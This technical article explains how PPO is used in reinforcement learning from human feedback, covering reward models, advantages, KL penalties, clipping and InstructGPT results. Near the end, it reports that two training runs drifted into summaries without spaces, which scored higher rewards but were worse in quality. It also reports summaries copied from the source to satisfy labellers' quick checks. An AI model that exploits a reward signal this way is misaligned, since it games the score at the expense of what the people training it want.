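# Proximal Policy Optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

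## From human comparisons to a reinforcement-learning problem

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a system's behaviour by trying actions, scoring the results and making the better-scoring actions more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using scores from a second model, which is fitted to people's judgements about which of several responses is best. The early successes of RLHF on language models, including the work that led to ChatGPT, used PPO. People judge finished responses, so the score usually arrives only at the end. But PPO adjusts the probability of every word fragment in the response, so it needs to estimate which fragments helped, a problem known as credit assignment.

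### Tokens and demonstrations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a piece of one: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until an end-of-text token comes up. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

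$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A rule like this, which gives each available action a probability, is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

A model pretrained on internet text learns to continue documents, so it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. Every position has a known target, so there is no credit assignment problem.

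Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitating demonstrations does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. Demonstrations are also expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is rarely a single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, which is the basis of the whole method.

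### Turning comparisons into a score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried something close to asking people for marks out of ten, and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful, so labellers instead choose between responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for the whole response.

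The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

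$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and another 0.3. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response is $\sigma(1.2)$, or about 77%. If the labeller does pick it, the loss is $-\log 0.77$, about 0.26, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks the other one, the loss is about 1.46, and training narrows the gap with a correction more than three times as strong.

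The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun stress, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.3. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. That fixes one overall constant, but labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so nothing in the loss forces the scores for different prompts to share a zero point. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is weak evidence about which response is better. Any method that uses these scores needs something to compare them against, and much of the machinery described below exists to provide it.

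### Why the score cannot simply be differentiated

With a reward model in hand, the goal is easy to write down. Find the parameters that make the average score as high as possible, over prompts from a dataset $D$ and responses from the policy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

(In practice trainers also subtract a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's token probabilities depart from those of a frozen reference model.)

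Ordinary neural-network training would compute how the score changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters to raise it. Although the reward model is a neural network, the chain of derivatives breaks at the sampling step because each token is a discrete choice. A slight change to a parameter shifts the probabilities slightly, but the drawn token either stays the same, leaving the score unchanged, or switches to a different token, making the score jump. A verifiable reward, meaning a score that comes from a rule such as "the final answer is correct", can add a second break, since the rule itself may have no derivative.

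The average score does have a slope. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, scoring 2 and 0, and the policy produces the better one with probability $p$. Each sample still scores 2 or 0, but the average is $2p$, which rises smoothly with $p$. In practice, there are far too many possible responses to calculate the average by summing over them all. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different texts.

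Policy-gradient methods get round this with a small piece of calculus, the log-derivative trick. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, for a given prompt

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch of sampled responses is enough to estimate it. The algorithm generates a response, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. Because the score only multiplies the update, the algorithm doesn't need the score's derivative, so the same algorithm works with a reward model, a unit test or an answer key.

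### One long action or many short ones

The formula above treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. The episode ends once the response is scored. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this setup a contextual bandit, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that many RLHF methods adopt it.

The same process also has a finer description, as a chain of decisions:

- The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.
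- The action $a_t$ is the next token.
- The transition is certain: the new state is the old one with the token appended.

Certainty of this kind is unusual in reinforcement learning. A robot that repeats a movement may end up somewhere slightly different, and Christiano and colleagues, working with simulated robots and video games, chose not to assume that they could return their system to an arbitrary earlier state. With text, anyone can go back to the middle of a response by feeding the same prefix in again. (The picture changes once a model calls tools or talks to a user mid-task, because outside text then enters the state.)

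In the token-level description, a reward $r_t$ can follow any token $t$. A terminal reward, the usual form of sparse reward in RLHF, is zero except at the last token, where it equals the score of the whole response. A dense reward is given at many points within the response, such as after each token, sentence or step of reasoning. Standard reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but RLHF normally does not, because the score belongs to the finished text and there is no principled reason to give the opening words less credit for it.

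On the face of it the choice of description changes nothing. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the policy gradient splits into

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

and every token gets the same weight, the score of the whole. What the token-level view adds is permission to use different weights at different positions. The literature is relaxed about the distinction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe their task as a "bandit environment" and in the same passage apply a KL penalty token by token, and they train a critic as well. PPO with a critic is, in Lambert's account, the canonical example of the token-level view.

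### Baseline, value and advantage

The basic policy gradient is correct on average and very noisy in any one batch. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 7, 8 and 9. All three numbers are positive, so all three responses get a push upward, and the weakness of the first shows only after many more samples. Subtracting 8 from each turns the weights into −1, 0 and 1, which is far more informative. The number subtracted is a baseline, $b$, and it may depend on the state:

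$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

$G_t$ is the total reward from position $t$ onwards. When the only reward comes at the end, $G_t$ equals the final score at every position. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because token probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all increase together and the baseline's contributions cancel. A baseline chosen for each prompt also removes the arbitrary zero point in the reward model's scores.

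The natural baseline is the score one should expect from here. That quantity is the value of a state, the average reward still to come if the current policy completes the response:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \mid s_t\big]$$

Nobody observes it directly. PPO trains a separate model, the critic, to predict it.

The advantage of a token is how much better things look after choosing it than the policy's average choice would have left them. Because transitions are certain, it reduces to a comparison of neighbouring values:

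$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

with the value set to zero once the response has ended. A toy case shows what this buys. A model answers a problem in three tokens, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before it starts, the policy succeeds half the time, so the value is 0.5. The first token picks a sound method and the value rises to 0.8. The second contains a slip and the value drops to 0.1. The third completes a wrong answer, and the reward is 0. The advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to −0.5, which is exactly the final reward minus the starting value.

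Treating the response as one action, with the same starting value as baseline, would give each of the three tokens a weight of −0.5, so the good first move would be penalised as much as the slip. Both updates are right on average over enough samples, but the token-level weights are much less noisy. Lambert lists the advantage as the weight with the lowest variance in theory, provided it can be computed accurately. Accuracy matters because the terminal reward doesn't reveal the 0.8 and the 0.1, and a critic that gets them wrong will assign credit to the wrong tokens.

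### From game clips to language models

In early RLHF work, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. They fitted a reward to each time step and modelled a person's choice as depending on the total reward in each clip. This turned preferences between clips into a dense reward, so the reward model did much of the credit assignment. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. They trained the agents with advantage actor-critic and trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor.

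Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2019, using PPO and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model gave each continuation one score. After training with 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation, with 60,000 choices, was less successful. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

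Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely and used larger models. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward was a single score for the entire summary, with no discounting. But the summaries were under 48 tokens long, so there were few tokens to which that score could be wrongly credited. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed it closely.

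Responses have since become much longer. Reasoning models' answers run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, according to Lambert. Many recipes for training reasoning models in 2025 and 2026 use critic-free methods related to PPO, such as GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Work on PPO's critic has also picked up again.

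## One round of PPO training on a language model

PPO trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The training program scores the responses, computes a reward and an advantage for every token, and uses them to update the policy and the critic. It then discards the responses, and the updated policy generates new ones in the next round. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues generated about 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds.

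### Four models and their jobs

The standard set-up uses four models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, arranged them in the usual way for a policy with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Starts as | Changes during PPO? | Job in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supervised fine-tuned model | Yes | Writes the responses |
| Reference model | The same fine-tuned model | No | Gives the probability each token had before reinforcement learning |
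| Reward model | A model trained on human comparisons | No | Gives each finished response one score |
| Critic | A copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |

Copying the reward model is a convenient way to start the critic, since both output a single number, but the reward model was trained to score finished responses and the critic has to score unfinished ones. Zheng and colleagues got similar results when they started the critic from the supervised model instead. Training the critic alone before updating the policy made the run more stable. The policy's starting point mattered far more than the critic's. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning and began PPO from the pretrained model, the policy lost much of its ability to write coherent language.

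PPO needs no reward model if a rule checks the answers, and no reference model if there is no KL penalty. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and no KL penalty, so their PPO baseline needed only a policy and a critic.

### Writing and scoring the responses

The training data for PPO contains only prompts. Nobody writes or labels anything during this stage, because the reward model scores the responses in place of human labellers. During PPO, InstructGPT generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt was used roughly eight times.

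The policy samples each token because always choosing the most likely one would produce the same response to a prompt every time, leaving no other responses to score. The program records the log-probability of each token as the policy generates it. Two later steps compare this value with another model's log-probability for the same token.

The other three models then process the finished response, each in a single pass. The reward model produces one score, taken at the end-of-text token. The reference model computes its own log-probability for each token the policy chose. The critic produces a value for every position.

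### The reward at each token

The program now combines the score and the KL penalty into a reward for each token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $T$ is the last token. Take a response of three tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a score of 2.0:

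| Token | Log-ratio to the reference model | KL part | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | – | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 1.90 |

A log-ratio of 0.5 means that the policy gave the token about 1.65 times the probability the reference model did, so the reward falls a little. The second token was less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so it gets a small bonus. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over all the tokens the policy might draw, can't be. Over many draws, the deductions therefore outweigh the bonuses whenever the two models differ.

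The three rewards add up to 1.87, which is the score of 2.0 minus 0.1 times the total log-ratio of 1.3. The KL term is a dense reward, given at every token. The score, which reflects human preferences, is a terminal reward, added at the third token because the response ended there. That token may have had little effect on the score.

The total reward from each token onwards is 1.87, 1.92 and 1.90 for the three tokens. Nearly all of each total is the shared score, and the small differences come entirely from the KL penalty. The rewards therefore measure precisely how far each token differed from the reference model, but don't show which token made the response good.

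Researchers disagree about how strong the KL penalty should be. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. Labellers' ratings were best with values of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long, stable runs, but they noted that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen little effect. Li and colleagues, who checked final answers by rule, used no penalty. These values are hard to compare because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores. A value of 0.05 constrains the model much more when scores typically differ by 0.5 than when they differ by 5. Zheng and colleagues normalised their scores before subtracting the penalty, which changes the spread.

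### Updating the policy and the critic

The program turns rewards and values into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a formula with a setting that controls how heavily it relies on the critic. At the setting that relies on the critic least, the advantage is the total reward from a token onwards minus the critic's prediction at that point. If the critic predicted 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2 before the three tokens in the example, their advantages are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.70. The third token gets about twice as much credit as each of the others, and almost all of that difference comes from the critic's predictions.

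The program then splits the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each. Each policy update raises the log-probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens with negative advantages. PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from the value recorded when the policy generated it.

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage change in the policy, but they measure it from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with its state at the start of the current round, while the KL penalty compares it with the same frozen model throughout training. A policy could make small changes over hundreds of rounds, staying well within the clipping range each time, and still end up far from where it started. Only the KL penalty discourages this cumulative drift.

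The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared gap between what it predicted at each token and the total reward that followed:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\psi(s_t) - G_t)^2\big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the critic's parameters. In the example, the critic's targets are 1.87, 1.92 and 1.90, so a single response teaches it very little about how the tokens differ. It has to pick that up from many responses that start alike and end with different scores.

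The number of steps to take on each batch is a compromise. Reusing responses saves generation time, but after the first step they come from a slightly outdated policy. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and went through them once. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the batch whole and went through it four times. Both groups worked with fairly short responses. Li and colleagues worked with reasoning traces thousands of tokens long and tried between 2 and 16 steps per batch. Their runs failed, some because the policy's choices became almost deterministic and others because they grew steadily more random. Taking a single step on the full batch reduced both problems, and the runs then stayed stable for hundreds of rounds.

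Training losses and reward do not reliably show whether a PPO run is improving the model's responses. Zheng and colleagues saw the losses converge and the reward climb while people and GPT-4 judged the responses no better. They recommend tracking response length, the KL divergence from the reference model, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next token. All three shifted noticeably when training went wrong.

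### What the four models cost

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls PPO's memory demand the "Four-Model Bottleneck". It estimates that a policy with 7 billion parameters and three other models of the same size need about 280 gigabytes, compared with 126 for ordinary fine-tuning. Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while computing gradients.

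The policy and the critic need far more memory than the reference and reward models because they are being trained. A frozen model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training also needs gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages, which bring the total to 18 bytes per parameter. At 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic therefore take 126 gigabytes each, and the reference and reward models take 14 each. Removing the critic would save nine times as much memory as removing the reference model. The graphics processors that Zheng and colleagues used hold 80 gigabytes each, so training even a policy of this size takes at least four of them.

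Researchers have found several ways to reduce the hardware PPO needs. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a critic of only 6 billion parameters each. Huang and colleagues moved the two frozen models into the computer's ordinary memory when they trained their largest policy. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a scheme that keeps only one full copy of the supervised model on the processors and represents the other three models as small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, with their own output layers. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a study of ways to reduce PPO's memory use, has no experiments on full fine-tuning with PPO, "due to its extreme cost".

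Training the critic also takes time. In a PPO run by Li and colleagues, with 1,024 responses per round of up to 4,096 tokens each, a typical round took 490 seconds. Generating the responses took 135 seconds. Updating the critic, which most developers discard when the run ends, took 134 seconds, more than a quarter of the round.

### InstructGPT's data and results

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. Many of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and a team of about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings.

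To get more comparisons from each prompt, the researchers asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Grouping the comparisons from each prompt into one training example prevented the overfitting and needed less computation.

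All three policies shared the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their critics started as copies of it. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic. It would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies.

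InstructGPT's results made PPO the standard method for several years. On prompts from customers excluded from the training data, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions, the figure was 71 ± 4%. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

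These comparisons measure the effect of the whole pipeline, not just PPO, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. A fairer test of the later stages compares InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which had learned from the same demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73% of those comparisons, plus or minus 2 points. That margin reflects the comparison data and the reward model as well as PPO, and the experiment included no other algorithm trained on the same data. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

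The whole procedure took far less computation than pretraining. The largest PPO run used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Mixing in pretraining data

PPO made the model more helpful and worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax", and worried that it would give developers a reason to prefer unaligned models. Their remedy was PPO-ptx, which alternates between learning from rewards and learning to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. It maximises

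$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls how much it counts. The program used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time. The models usually known as InstructGPT are this variant.

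For the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt, the scores were as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs, F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

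The mix recovered most of what PPO had lost and hardly affected labellers' preferences. It worked less well when the prompts contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of the decline from GPT-3's score happened during supervised fine-tuning, before PPO.

The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier model. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the KL penalty acts only on responses to the PPO prompts. It does not directly constrain how the model handles other kinds of text, many of which the pretraining data covers. Zheng and colleagues also found that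 PPO lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, and that mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller.

### Small choices that matter

For several years, researchers outside the large laboratories struggled to repeat these results, partly because much of PPO's behaviour depends on details that papers leave out. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch and documented more than 20 such details. They used openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random seeds.

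The reward model's training loss applies only at the end-of-text token, so its output anywhere else is meaningless. In one example, the outputs partway through a response fell as low as −7.04, while the valid score at the end was 0.65. A response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed reward of −1. This also trains the policy to finish within the limit, provided that finished responses usually score above −1. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its initial value estimates in the middle of responses are also meaningless, and training has to correct them.

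Padding, the tokens added to bring all the sequences in a batch to the same length, can cause a related problem. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding and exclude padding from the supervised loss. This also excludes the real end-of-text tokens, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

They also turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability on every pass. This adds noise to the KL penalty and to the ratio used in clipping, which should equal exactly 1 before the first update.

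Normalisation is less settled. Huang and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as most PPO programs do. When they also rescaled the rewards, the policy wrote shorter summaries, which won fewer comparisons, but at equal lengths it performed about the same with and without this rescaling. Zheng and colleagues recommend a different kind of reward normalisation, based on a running average, and also clip extreme values. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports that with running averages, the gradient stays about the same size throughout training and the model gradually deteriorates late in the run. Reward normalisation seems worth testing for each project.

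The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step. Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in all three stages without searching over other values. The InstructGPT results suggest there is little room to go higher, since Ouyang and colleagues found that, without the pretraining mix, every PPO run on their two smaller models diverged at rates above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward normalisation, but they justify most of the other details by reasoning and by the fact that their pipeline worked.

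Performance improved with model size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The PPO summaries were longer than those of the supervised models, which could have biased the judge's ratings, but they still won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

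The researchers also compared the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries with what the pretrained model would have written. Most tokens were the ones the pretrained model rated most likely, and the changes clustered at the beginning and end of the summaries. If that holds more widely, only a small share of a response's tokens need to change, and an algorithm that spreads credit evenly assigns most of it to tokens that don't.

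Two of the four runs at the smallest size failed badly. Their policies drifted far from the reference model and learned to write summaries without spaces between words. These summaries earned higher total rewards than those from the healthy runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

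## The clipped update: how PPO limits each change to the model

PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Its clipping rule limits how much the objective rewards moving away from the policy that generated that batch.

### Why reusing a batch is risky

The policy gradient is an average over responses written by the current policy. To learn from slightly older responses, the algorithm weights each token by how much its probability has changed since it was generated:

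$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the round. Training maximises the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. This average is called a surrogate objective because it stands in for the policy's true performance. Before the first step, every ratio $\rho_t$ is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

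The surrogate becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Suppose a token with a probability of 0.1 gets an advantage of +1 because one response happened to turn out well. Raising its probability to 0.9 multiplies its contribution to the objective by nine, based on a single sample. The ratio also corrects only for the choice of each token, not for the text before it. A changed policy would write different openings, which the batch doesn't contain. A bad update also makes the next batch worse, because the updated policy generates its responses.

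### The bound in trust region policy optimisation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much the surrogate could mislead. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) rests on a lower bound for the new policy's true performance:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

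$L_{\text{old}}$ is the surrogate's prediction of performance, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The two sides are equal when the policy doesn't change, so an update that raises the right-hand side must also raise true performance.

The guarantee is impractical to use directly. With a typical discount of 0.99, $C$ is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty allows only tiny steps. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen limit, which defines the trust region.

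The bound is even weaker for language models, because RLHF normally uses no discount, and $\gamma = 1$ makes $C$ infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for a response of $T$ tokens, with a penalty of $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$. Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest total variation at any position, meaning the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, moving 0.001 of the probability gives a penalty of about 2, the largest possible drop in reward. The theory is a reason to keep updates small, but at this length it gives little practical guidance on how small.

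### The clipped objective

TRPO's constraint also requires second-order optimisation, which uses information about how the KL divergence curves around the current parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient steps. They replaced the constraint with a change to the objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

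The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show what the minimum does:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
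| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

In the first and last rows, the token's probability has moved a long way in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token has no effect on the update. In the middle rows, the probability has moved the wrong way, usually because of updates driven by other tokens. The minimum is then the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back.

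Clipping without the minimum would remove the gradient in all four cases and leave those mistakes uncorrected. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

Clipping has no effect on the first step on each batch, when every ratio should be 1. Li and colleagues stabilised their long-reasoning runs by taking one step on each full batch, which avoids stale data without relying on clipping. Even with several steps per batch, clipping can be rare, affecting under 5% of the loss in some RLHF runs.

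### The 2017 ablation

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds for each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 0.82 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.9–1.1 ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 0.76 |
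| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.7–1.3 ($\epsilon = 0.3$) | 0.70 |
| None | −0.39 |

The negative score comes from one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, where training without a limit produced a policy far worse than random. The experiment is good evidence that some limit is needed when reusing data, but weaker evidence for clipping in particular, since the best KL penalties came within 0.1 of the best clipping result. The policies were also networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, very different from a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

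### Two different limits with similar names

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested KL penalties that measure divergence from the policy at the start of the round, which is also the policy that clipping uses for comparison. The KL penalty in RLHF measures divergence from the frozen reference model instead.

Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 under the reference model and 0.30 at the start of round 200, and is now 0.33. Its clipping ratio is 0.33 / 0.30 = 1.1, well within the clipping range. The RLHF penalty instead uses the token's log-ratio to the reference model, which is $\log(0.33/0.10)$, or about 1.19, a considerable change.

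Trainers can use either limit without the other. *DAPO*, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, keeps clipping but drops the reference penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

### The ratio can still escape

Clipping stops a token's own gradient from pushing its probability further, but doesn't hold that probability in place. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates from other tokens can still push a clipped one further out. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, can do the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on standard control tasks, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the intended limit was 1.2. Among more than a million samples, the overall gradient would have pushed a clipped ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

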